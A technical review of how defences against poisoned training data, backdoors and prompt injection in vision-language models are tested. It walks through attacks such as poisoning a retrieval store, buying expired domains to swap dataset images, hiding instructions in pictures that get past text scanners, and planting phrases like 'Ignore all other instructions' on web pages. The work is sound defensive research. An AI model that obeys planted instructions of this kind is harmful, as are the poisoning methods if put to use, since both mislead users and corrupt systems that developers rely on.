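A defender can examine a retrieval store before anyone asks a question and compare its items with one another. In the mismatched attack, all five planted pairs for a question contain the same picture. Deleting duplicate pictures cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 98% to 54%, but had no effect on the matching pairs, whose pictures all differ. In a second store, of 335,135 pairs, cleaning every picture with an image generator lowered the success rate of matching pairs by 66 percentage points and that of mismatched pairs by only 4. The cleaning took about 23 hours on four large GPUs and reduced accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%.

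Yang and colleagues tried seven filters on the chest X-ray store. For systems that retrieve five items, the most effective filter discards pairs whose picture and text don't match. It reduced the share of queries with a planted item among the top five from 75.87% to 57.89%, while the other six left it above 70%. None of the seven counts how often each item is retrieved. Since 40 planted items took first place for a third of the queries, each came first, on average, more than 45 times as often as the average clean item. A defender might spot this by logging retrievals, although some genuine X-rays near the centre of a cluster would also come up often.

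Yang and colleagues also asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the altered reports among 200 medical texts. The students' F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flagged texts that are poisoned, averaged 0.49 when 20 of the texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. Yang and colleagues conclude that experts struggle to find the poison, especially when it is rare. But F1 falls as poison becomes rarer even if the reader's skill stays the same. Someone who caught 80% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged one clean text in six, about 30 each time, would get almost exactly these two scores, so the students may have noticed most of the altered reports.

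## How test collections for defences are assembled

A detector's score depends partly on the test builder's choices, such as which harmless items to include and which items the detector's developers may see beforehand.

An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows these choices in order. An online shop uses a VLM assistant to read listings from outside sellers, each with a picture and a description. The shop wants to test a detector that flags listings designed to manipulate the assistant.

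### The attacker, the clean material and the goals

People who build a test collection start by deciding what the attacker can do. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews attacks that use diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators. It records the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries allowed and the access to the target. In the shop example, the attacker is a dishonest seller who chooses the picture and the description but cannot see the model's weights or change what customers ask.

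Without such limits, a collection may test for the wrong attacker. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) contains 47,524 ready-made attacks on VLMs. They are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get an answer the model should refuse, so the attacker writes the whole input. A detector could catch all of them and still miss a product listing that contains a polite request for the assistant to recommend a bad kettle.

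The shop then collects 10,000 harmless listings as its clean items, 2,500 from each of four sources: studio photographs, customers' snapshots, screenshots of web pages and scanned leaflets. It will build its attacks on pictures from the same four sources, because otherwise a detector could tell clean pictures from attacks by their source.

Clean data should also contain ordinary mistakes. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit first released in 2024, can add noise to the data or give a quarter of the items wrong labels before it inserts any poison. An accidental wrong label looks much like dirty-label poison, so in a test without such mistakes, every mismatch looks suspicious. With the wrong labels, the detectors' average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.2%. It is hard to say whether the detectors improved, because at the toolkit's default poison rate of 10%, a detector that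 flagged nothing would be 90% accurate.

The builders then choose what the attacks should achieve and how to word them. The shop writes 50 goals, such as hiding a safety warning, and words each in 20 ways, because a detector could memorise the instructions if they used only a few phrases. This gives 1,000 instructions. Gallivanone and colleagues gathered goals from four earlier collections, had GPT-5.4 help write 747 more, and removed near-duplicates, which left 7,826 goals in 55 subcategories.

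### Inserting the attacks and checking that they work

The shop inserts each instruction in five ways, called attack families: bold print on the picture, faint lettering, tiny pixel changes, a sentence in the description, and a split between picture and description. This makes 5,000 attacks, each on a different clean listing, whose original stays in the collection as the attack's clean twin.

The method of insertion can give an attack away. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a collection of images, videos and audio recordings with planted instructions. For a user's question $U$, a picture $M$, an opening phrase $T$ such as "Ignore all other instructions" and an injected instruction $I$, the clean and attacked inputs are

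$$(U, M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (U, W(M, T \oplus I)).$$

Here $\oplus$ joins the two texts, and $W$ prints the result in black on a white panel and attaches the panel to the left or right of the picture. The clean pictures have no panel. Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the VLM's internal activations to separate the two kinds of input, and it was 100% accurate on the test set. A detector that recognised only white panels would get the same score. Adding clean pictures with harmless text on the same kind of panel would show whether their classifier is detecting the instructions or only the panel.

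An inserted attack may also do nothing, so the shop runs all 5,000 on its assistant:

| Invented attack family | Tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Bold print | 1,000 | 900 |
| Faint lettering | 1,000 | 600 |
| Pixel changes | 1,000 | 300 |
| Sentence in the description | 1,000 | 780 |
| Divided instruction | 1,000 | 420 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 |

Suppose a detector catches 1,900 of the 2,000 failed attacks but only 1,800 of the 3,000 that work. Its recall is 74% over all attempts but 60% over the successful ones. The shop therefore keeps the failed attacks in a separate file. It may still want to know which sellers tried and failed, but catching them shouldn't raise the detector's main score.

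A test collection can contain far more failed attacks than successful ones. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. It records six stages for each attempt, from whether the assistant retrieved the email to whether the attack fully succeeded. In the first phase, 0.814% of attempts fully succeeded, and in the second, 0.337% did.

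In tests by Lu and colleagues, an undefended Qwen2-VL-7B carried out 25.1% of the instructions planted in images, and InternVL3.5-8B carried out 8.6%. An attack can still do damage when the model doesn't carry out the planted instruction. Qwen2-VL answered 49.6% of the users' questions correctly with clean images and 30.9% with attacked ones. People who build test collections therefore have to decide whether an attack that only spoils the answer counts as successful.

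An attack that works on one model may fail on another. Gallivanone and colleagues tested about 1,100 attacks from each of their five families on 15 models. One family, which disguises a request as text inside a picture, succeeded 84.6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 2.8% on Claude Opus 4.7. Another succeeded 83.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 74.8% on Claude Opus 4.7. A single automated judge labelled the attacks as successes or failures, and nobody checked its labels by hand. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language-model security, lists unchecked labels from language models among the field's pitfalls. Gallivanone and colleagues advise readers to treat the rates as relative.

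### Harmless items that look like attacks

If all the clean listings look ordinary, a detector can score well by flagging anything unusual. The shop therefore adds 1,000 hard negatives, harmless items chosen because they resemble attacks. Half have washing instructions printed in the same type and place as the attacks. The other half are real listings with wording such as "ignore the old label". Without them, a detector that flagged all such print or wording might pass the test and then block ordinary packaging.

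*InjecGuard* (2024) systematically builds hard negatives from text. It compares how often each word appears in known attacks and in ordinary requests, and keeps words that are much more common in attacks. It then removes words picked out by mistake and uses language models to write harmless sentences with the rest. The resulting dataset, NotInject, has 113 sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three. *CAPTURE* (2025) places trigger words from NotInject in harmless requests that fit a particular application, because the same word may be normal in one application and odd in another.

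A hard negative image has to match the attacks in layout, amount of text and kind of picture, as well as in the words it contains.

### Yoga photographs as clean images

Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, asked three VLMs to decide whether inputs contained a prompt injection. They took 2,000 attack images from WAInjectBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents that browse the web, including malicious pop-ups, user posts and page elements. The 1,072 clean images were 1,000 photographs of yoga poses and 72 pictures from a public prompt-injection dataset. None of the VLMs flagged any of the clean images.

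A detector could separate most of these images by the kind of picture alone. Suppose it labelled every yoga photograph clean and flagged everything else. If none of the attack images shows yoga, it would catch all 2,000 attacks and wrongly flag 72 clean images, for an accuracy of 97.7%. The three VLMs scored 99.3%, 98.0% and 91.1%.

The VLMs probably didn't use this shortcut, because Li and Li did not train them on the collection. They gave each VLM four examples from a separate set, two harmless and two malicious. A VLM that looks for planted instructions in a yoga photograph has nothing to find, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how it would treat harmless web pages. Even for pictures like the other 72, zero false alarms is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

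The text results support this concern. The clean texts included comments, emails, captions and web text, so they resembled the attacks more closely. Two of the three models wrongly flagged 30 of the 120 clean texts, or 25%. The third flagged none of them but missed 60 of the 210 attacks.

Li and Li added the clean images to measure false positives. They call the yoga photographs "challenging edge cases" because safety filters often misjudge complex postures, but a posture doesn't resemble a planted instruction. They also describe a better hard negative, a lecture slide on AI security that quotes "ignore all previous instructions". Their collection seems to contain no such slide, because a simple baseline that searched the text in each image for listed phrases also had no false positives. They list no clean screenshots to match the attacked web pages.

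Matched screenshots matter even more for WebInject, an attack that hides faint pixel patterns in web pages. For this test, Li and Li told the VLMs that real websites favour flat, clean colours and that texture usually indicates an attack. Gemini-2.0-Flash then caught 499 of 500 attacks (99.8%), compared with 66.2% under the general instructions. The 500 clean images came from the same set of 1,072. The result cannot show whether the VLM would also flag a harmless web page with a grainy photograph or heavy compression, which could be tested using screenshots of the same pages without the pattern.

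### Duplicates, splits and thresholds

Before dividing the collection, the shop removes near-duplicates, because a detector could otherwise recognise test items from copies in its training data. If a test picture has one near-copy, a random split that assigns 60% of items to training will put that copy there about 60% of the time. The shop compares clean items only with other clean items and attacks only with other attacks, since an attack and its clean twin are supposed to be almost identical. Removing the near-duplicates leaves 9,600 ordinary clean listings, 2,800 successful attacks and 960 hard negatives.

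Removing similar goals does not remove all similar attacks. In PHANTOM, two of the five families use nearly the same instruction text and vary the picture. They account for 21,550 items, or 45% of the collection. After a random split, a detector could catch them all by recognising two text templates. Gallivanone and colleagues found that about 9% to 12% of the prompts in two other families were redundant, depending on the similarity threshold. *Chasing Shadows* found that 65.2% of the papers it reviewed had, or probably had, data leakage, which includes test data in the training set and training data that would be unavailable in practice.

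The shop reserves all divided instructions and all scanned leaflets for testing. It splits the remaining examples into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and keeps each attack in the same split as its clean version.

| Part of the invented collection | Attacks | Ordinary clean listings | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,080 | 4,320 | 432 |
| Validation | 360 | 1,440 | 144 |
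| Test, three known sources | 660 | 1,440 | 144 |
| Test, leaflets | 700 | 2,400 | 240 |

A detector gives each item a score, and the threshold is the score above which it raises an alarm. The shop sets the threshold on the validation part, at the point where 5% of ordinary clean listings trigger an alarm, and only then runs the test:

| Part of the invented test | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Known families, known sources | 342 of 360 (95%) |
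| Divided instructions, known sources | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Known families, leaflets | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Divided instructions, leaflets | 45 of 100 (45%) |

The detector wrongly flags 5.5% of ordinary clean listings from the known sources and 12% of the leaflets. It wrongly flags more of the hard negatives, 25% from the known sources and 35% from the leaflets. A random split would have put every family and source in the training data, and the shop might have seen only figures like the 95%.

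If the shop now raised the threshold until only 5% of the leaflets triggered an alarm, it would be using the test's answers, and it won't have answers for new listings. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, also searches for thresholds using test scores, but it presents the result as the lowest attainable false positive rate.

A threshold fixed in advance can be useless if it comes from different data. Li and Li tested their own version of SnapGuard, a detector that measures visual noise, with fixed thresholds. It flagged all 3,072 images as attacks, so its 65.1% accuracy is just the share of attacks in the set. They attribute the false alarms to features of legitimate web pages, such as dense text, although most of their clean images show yoga. Choosing thresholds on validation images would have tested more fairly whether the method can separate attacks from clean images.

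### What four collections contain

Lu and colleagues took the most care over the split. They assumed that a developer knows what ordinary users do but cannot predict an attacker's words, so they changed the words between parts:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image items | 10,312 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Opening phrases | 442 | 100 others | One fixed phrase |
| Injected instructions | General requests | Eight kinds of language task | Print ten random characters |
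| Insertion in images | White panel | White panel | White panel |

A detector cannot pass by memorising the instructions it saw in training. But all the pictures come from one question-answering dataset, and the white panel never changes, so the split does not test whether a detector works on images from a new source or text inserted in a new way.

BackdoorMBTI covers training-time poisoning. It combines 11 datasets, 17 attacks and seven defences, and trains models on the poisoned data to measure whether the backdoor works. It covers images, text and audio, but its main datasets put them in separate classification tasks, so it doesn't test poisoned image-caption pairs or the paired triggers that BackdoorVLM later examined.

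| Collection | Attacks | Clean items | Check that attacks work | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM | 47,524 jailbreaks | None described | Samples on 15 models | No split described |
| ARGUS | Instructions in images, video and audio | Originals without the inserted text or speech | Yes, on five models | Wording and goals |
| MPIDetector sets | 2,500 images, 210 texts | 1,072 images, 120 texts | None reported | Separate examples, no training |
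| BackdoorMBTI | 17 backdoor attacks | Standard datasets, with optional errors | Yes, on trained models | Test items |

### When the collection also trains the detector

A flaw in a test collection makes a score misleading, and a detector trained on the same collection can learn the flaw. A classifier trained on the MPIDetector images could learn to separate yoga photographs from web pages, and would then flag harmless web pages once deployed. Gallivanone and colleagues suggest using PHANTOM to develop defences, but a developer would have to add clean items from elsewhere, and the detector might learn to tell the sources apart.

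Training and testing then both need hard negatives, with different items in each. *CAPTURE* used 339 for training and kept 171 for validation and testing. But separate items may not be enough if the same method produced them all. *PIDS-Bench* added 419 hard negatives, written around security-related language, to the training data of two detectors. One detector's false positive rate on similar test items fell from 48% to 0.1%, but most of the false alarms remained on 872 harmless items from outside sources. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 100 to 419 to rule out a shortage of examples as the cause. The detectors had probably learned the style of the added examples, so a test needs some hard negatives from a source that the training data doesn't use.

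Hard negatives in training can also make a detector miss attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that read the output of other programs. For certain attacks in the training data, the study added a clean twin with the same output at the same point in the agent's work, but without the injection. It also added harmless material from ordinary runs. On applications absent from training, false alarms on clean twins fell from 39% to 6%, but detection of plain attacks also fell, from 89% to 58%.

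The same detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless item, barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92. Because the detector still ranked items about as well overall, some of the lost detection may come from a threshold that no longer suited the new applications. Setting the threshold on validation data from several other applications might recover part of that loss while causing more false alarms.

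## How realistic the tests are, from literature audits and field reports

Few researchers test a defence as carefully as the shop in the invented example tested its detector. Abad and colleagues reviewed the tests of 183 backdoor defences, then ran 16 defences themselves under harder conditions.

### The audit of 183 papers

Abad and colleagues collected the papers on backdoor defences that nine leading conferences, four in computer security and five in AI, published from 2018 to 2025. They found 181 papers and added two from elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because other researchers so often use them for comparison. The sample otherwise leaves out journals and other conferences. They recorded each paper's datasets, attacks, poison rates and assumptions by hand.

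Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. According to the review's conclusion, the 73% were tested only on the two simpler datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that most defences were tested on three datasets.

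The attacks were old as well as simple. The two most common, a visible patch and a blended pattern, date from 2017, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Abad and colleagues say clean-label attacks have been largely overlooked. Only nine of the 183 papers reported how hard their attacks were to notice.

The review contradicts itself on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Its introduction says that researchers almost never test against them, but by its own count 58% of defences were tested this way (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The count is better evidence than the remark, although a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without trying a strong one.

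Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model and 33% work during training. Fewer than 5% work before training, so a developer who wants to filter a web corpus can draw on very little of this research. Most papers don't discuss how the defence affects an unattacked model, and only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

### The same kinds of defence under harder conditions

Abad and colleagues completed 2,798 runs on image classifiers, combining three datasets, four classifier designs, five attacks and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. The runs took more than 170 days of computing time. They did not cover captions, vision-language models or paired triggers.

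Most of the defences failed on harder datasets. On MNIST, the defences NAD and PDB cut the attack success rate (ASR) to between about 10% and 18%, and the classifiers stayed 92% to 99% accurate. On ImageNet-1K, NAD ruined the classifiers' accuracy and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Only Metasift, which picks out clean examples before training, still worked. It kept the ASR below 1% and accuracy at about 71% against three kinds of trigger.

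Even so, Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives averages for that dataset over attacks and classifier designs.

| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | ASR at 0.5% poison | ASR at 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 95.3% |

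A classifier with 12.6% accuracy is useless, even if few attacks succeed against it. The steep rise for Spectral Signatures may be partly due to stronger attacks, since more poison usually makes a backdoor more reliable.

The clean-label attack in these experiments, Narcissus, was especially hard to stop on CIFAR-100. Two defences, AIBD and Metasift, blocked it but reduced accuracy to single digits. A third, Trap and Replace, left an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. Narcissus could not reach the higher poison rates because a clean-label attacker can poison only pictures of the target class. One class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K.

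Chance also affects the results. When Abad and colleagues repeated one patch attack ten times, accuracy hardly changed, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a good result from a single run may be due to luck.

The tests used the default settings from each defence's published code, so some defences would probably do better with tuning. However, a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect, or whether there is one, has little basis for tuning them.

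### Research on multimodal backdoors

*Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines 16 papers on multimodal models. Fourteen of them built a dataset or adapted an existing one, and the other two reused an earlier dataset unchanged. A quarter of the papers justified their assumptions about the attacker, and fewer than 20% tested anything outside their main set-up. The preprint does not explain how it chose the papers, and the sample is so small that each paper accounts for about six percentage points.

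The preprint's main example is BadCLIP, an attack that reportedly succeeds more than 99% of the time at poison rates below 1%. One defence cut the success rate from 99.83% to 2.76%, while CleanCLIP failed against the attack. The preprint attributes such disagreements to differences in datasets and prompt wording. It also claims that the reported gains in robustness largely disappear when everyone uses the same data and prompts, but gives no figures. It cites two different attacks named BadCLIP together, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different attacks.

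According to the two reviews, researchers who work on image classifiers share datasets that are too easy, while those who work on multimodal models hardly share datasets at all, so their results are hard to compare.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in their systems. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% had public training data and let outsiders submit inputs, as a backdoor attack requires.

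Training data that is closed to outsiders may still come from public sources. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% got more than half of their data from public sources. In the whole sample, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by others, so a poisoned model could reach them even if nobody tampered with their own data.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with an earlier survey of the research literature. Of the 32 backdoor papers in that survey, 20 poisoned between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents got between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources, and an attacker would have to control all of that public data to match the experiments.

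The respondents worked on all kinds of AI projects in 2023, mostly for companies based in Europe or North America. A company that trains a VLM on the open web exposes much more of its data than most respondents did. The 4.7% figure is therefore useful for describing ordinary business systems, but not CLIP or the VLMs built on it.

### Demonstrated attacks

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of several web-scale image datasets an outsider could control by buying expired domains. They looked up each dataset's domains from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked these by the number of images per dollar. Expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 2.9 million. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of the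 dataset, or about 200,000 images.

Older datasets were more exposed because more of their images were on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010, compared with 0.29% for the English part of LAION's 2022 collection. But even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains lapsed in that time. On the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

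A poisoned image has no effect unless someone downloads it, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests to them for a year. They returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, from all six domains, and made few unrelated requests. LAION-400M had at least ten such downloads a month. Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets in six months.

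The researchers tested whether the attack works when the buyer cannot change the captions. They picked suitable captions in LAION-400M whose images they could have bought for a total of $1,000, and replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset. A CLIP-type model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The poison rate was 0.00025%. The tests show that targeted poisoning can be cheap even without control over captions, but they did not include a backdoor with a trigger.

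The evidence for a newer attack is weaker. In 2026 the security company DeepKeep claimed that instructions hidden in images could take control of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. IT-Online reports that when DeepKeep put such an image in a public code repository and asked a model to add an information page to a website, the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that an attacker could use. DeepKeep says that slanted or distorted lettering got past text-recognition scanners, but the models could still read it.

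This claim comes from DeepKeep, a vendor whose products address the problem. DeepKeep says that success rates varied between models, but it does not give the rates or say how often the models behaved normally. The claim is plausible, since Zhu had already made a VLM follow faint lettering in photographs. DeepKeep describes its own tests, not an attack by criminals, and it disclosed the flaw to OpenAI and Anthropic.

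### Attempts seen in public

Carlini and colleagues also looked for past attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, one domain fitted the pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and saw nothing malicious. This makes a very large attack unlikely, but their sample could easily have missed a small one, and their own simulated attack needed only 1,000 images.

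Artists openly poison images with Nightshade, a tool that was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, according to *Nightshade* (2023). By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). These figures don't measure how many altered images artists posted or how many entered a training set. Companies may also be able to clean the images. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes a program that automatically detects and removes both tools' alterations.

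TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider group of people who want to feed future models false or corrupted material. It reports their aims and some of their tools, but no measured effect on a model.

Live web pages containing instructions for AI systems are much better documented. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from two services that scan internet servers. They confirmed that 15,387 of the 31,206 total matches were instructions meant for an AI system.

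Fifty-four templates account for 95% of these instructions, and the most common one tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. In Common Crawl, the confirmed cases came from 285 sites, and about 80% were in material from the site's own operator. It is less common for an outsider to plant an instruction in a comment or listing, as the dishonest seller does in the shop example.

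Their purposes also differ from those in most test collections. The table counts the confirmed instructions by purpose, and one instruction can have several.

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
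| Steal data | 13 |

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people reviewed them. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests to keep AI systems away, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context to a summary. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many there were, so the increase could represent few pages. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

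These searches provide little evidence about instructions in images, because they look for known phrases in text. They would also miss text instructions in unfamiliar words. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the code, so an agent that works only from screenshots would never see them.

### Evidence of harm

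Neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Google traced any loss to the instructions they found. To estimate the risk, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing such instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. An agent that can send messages or spend money could do more damage than a bad summary, even if it rarely complies.

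The closest evidence of a visible effect on deployed systems concerns text. ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a defence conference, cites a study of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing domains associated with the network. The material therefore reached the chatbots' answers, but they may have found it through a web search, so the citations do not show that training on it changed the models.

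Companies may have missed attacks, because successful targeted poisoning barely changes a model's ordinary scores, or they may have noticed attacks and not reported them. Grosse and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, which did report cases of poisoning in practice. The lack of public cases therefore gives reason to doubt that poisoning has caused widespread, obvious damage, but it is only weak evidence that small attacks haven't happened.

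### Six criteria for a realistic test

The audits and field reports suggest six conditions for a realistic test of a defence:

- The attacker has only the access that a real outsider, such as the buyer of a lapsed domain or a dishonest seller, could get.
- The number of poisoned items is within the attacker's reach. Since expired domains held only 0.71% of LAION-400M, nobody could have poisoned even 1% of it by buying domains. A dishonest contributor could, however, supply 1% of a small fine-tuning set.
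- The clean data contains ordinary changes and mistakes. Of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. A detector that treated every changed file as an attack would discard the other 1.8 million.
- The collection includes natural hard negatives. In Common Crawl alone, Khodayari and colleagues rejected 15,785 of 27,860 matches, many of them from pages such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Test builders could use such pages directly, without having to invent any.
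- Someone has confirmed that the attacks work on the model under protection. A collection of instructions copied from live pages would consist mostly of failures, given the 8% ceiling on compliance.
- The results reflect a realistic share of attacks. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions on about 8 pages per million in Common Crawl, while 65% of the images in one of MPIDetector's tests were attacks. At 8 per million, a detector with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would raise about 6,000 false alarms for every real one.

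The last figure is a rough guide, because a keyword search misses some attacks and agents do not visit pages at random. An attacker can also place an instruction where a particular agent is likely to look.

### What artificial tests are good for

A test can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. BackdoorVLM, for instance, found out why its small patch had failed by changing only the poison rate. Nobody could learn this from live web pages, because the attacker, the content and the model all change at once. Other researchers can also repeat an artificial test exactly, whereas a web page may disappear.

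Artificial tests also have more reliable labels, because the builders know which items they poisoned. Khodayari and colleagues had to infer each instruction's purpose from its context. About half of their confirmed cases were in the technical headers that servers send with a page, and the researchers counted every match there as genuine, assuming such phrases would not appear by accident. It is unclear whether "do not train on this content" should count as an attack, and a detector's score would depend on the answer.

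Artificial tests can cover attacks that criminals have not yet tried. The instructions on live web pages are crude and repetitive, so a detector could catch nearly all of them by memorising 54 templates and still miss a carefully altered image. Some experiments would also be unethical outside a laboratory, which is why Carlini and colleagues swapped images only in their own copy of LAION-400M.

Test builders can estimate how a detector would perform at a realistic attack rate without reproducing that rate in the test. At 8 attacks per million pages, a collection with 1,000 attacks would need about 125 million pages. Builders can instead measure recall on a concentrated set of confirmed attacks and the false positive rate on a separate, large set of natural clean items, then calculate the expected results for any poison rate. The lower the false positive rate they want to demonstrate, the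 more clean items they need. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 8 per million, they would have to run the detector on about 375,000 clean pages, drawn at random from those it will process in use, with no false alarms.

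## Tests of defences against poisoned training data

Only a few published defences filter a corpus before training. Li and colleagues compared theirs, TraceGuard, with three others on 19 attacks. These include attacks on image-caption training, attacks on the fine-tuning of vision-language models, and attacks first designed for image encoders alone.

### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter encodes each image and its caption with CLIP, measures their cosine similarity and discards the pairs with the lowest scores. LAION-400M was filtered this way. This filtering cannot catch images that someone swaps in later after buying a lapsed domain, so a developer would have to run the filter again on the downloaded files.

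VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to check whether a picture matches its text. A VLM can notice details that a single similarity score misses, but VDC still judges each pair separately. VDC and similarity scoring both look for text that doesn't match its picture, so they have little to detect in clean-label poison, where the text and picture match.

A third kind of filter compares each example with others in the corpus. An image-caption pair that looks plausible by itself may look odd beside similar images or captions. TraceGuard works this way, on the argument that poisoned examples must push training in a common direction to succeed.

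### Neighbour support

TraceGuard's basic measure is called neighbour support. For a picture $x_i$ with text $y_i$, the filter finds the $k$ pictures with the most similar encodings. It then averages the similarity between $y_i$ and the texts that accompany those pictures:

$$S_{x \to y}(i) = \frac{\cos(t_i, t_{j_1}) + \dots + \cos(t_i, t_{j_k})}{k}.$$

Here $j_1, \dots, j_k$ are the examples with the nearest pictures, $t_i$ is the encoding of the text $y_i$, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. The reverse measure, $S_{y \to x}$, takes the $k$ nearest texts and averages the similarity of their pictures to $x_i$. An example is suspicious if either measure is low.

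The table works through three cases with invented similarities and $k = 2$. Li and colleagues used $k = 10$.

| Pair | Similarity to the nearest pictures' captions | $S_{x \to y}$ | Similarity to the nearest captions' pictures | $S_{y \to x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo, "a dog on the lawn" | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Dog photo, "a basketball on a court" | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 |
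| One of three copies of that photo, each with a different basketball caption | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 |

A single mislabelled picture of a dog has low support in both directions. With three copies, the nearest pictures to each copy are the other two, whose captions also mention basketball, so the image-to-text support looks normal. The text-to-image support is still low, because the most similar captions belong to real pictures of basketballs.

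A CLIP score would also catch these dogs. Shadowcast is harder to detect because its altered photographs of Biden have true captions. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples, image-to-text support caught only 17% of Shadowcast's poisoned examples, while a related measure, neighbour disagreement, caught 90%. Neighbour disagreement moves from each example to others with similar pictures, and from those to others with similar texts. It then repeats the search from the same example in the opposite order. For an ordinary pair, both searches should lead to similar examples. For an altered photograph of Biden, the first search begins with pictures of Trump and the second with texts about Biden.

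TraceGuard has three more features. One measures how much less similar an example is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other, for instance when the pictures are alike but the texts are not. Another records how often the example's most common phrase occurs in the corpus. The last measures how much support rises when the filter deletes a phrase from the text.

None of TraceGuard's features worked on every attack. Phrase frequency caught all the poison in Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack that combines an ordinary trigger word with small pixel changes, but only 2% of the poison in Shadowcast. TraceGuard therefore has to combine its features, because the one that matters for a given attack is not known in advance.

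### From rankings to removals

The filter ranks the corpus by each feature and combines the results into five rankings. For each example, it then counts how many of the five rankings have that example in their top 10%. The count is usually 0 or 1 for an ordinary example, and its average over the whole corpus is always 0.5, because each of the five rankings adds 0.1 to the average.

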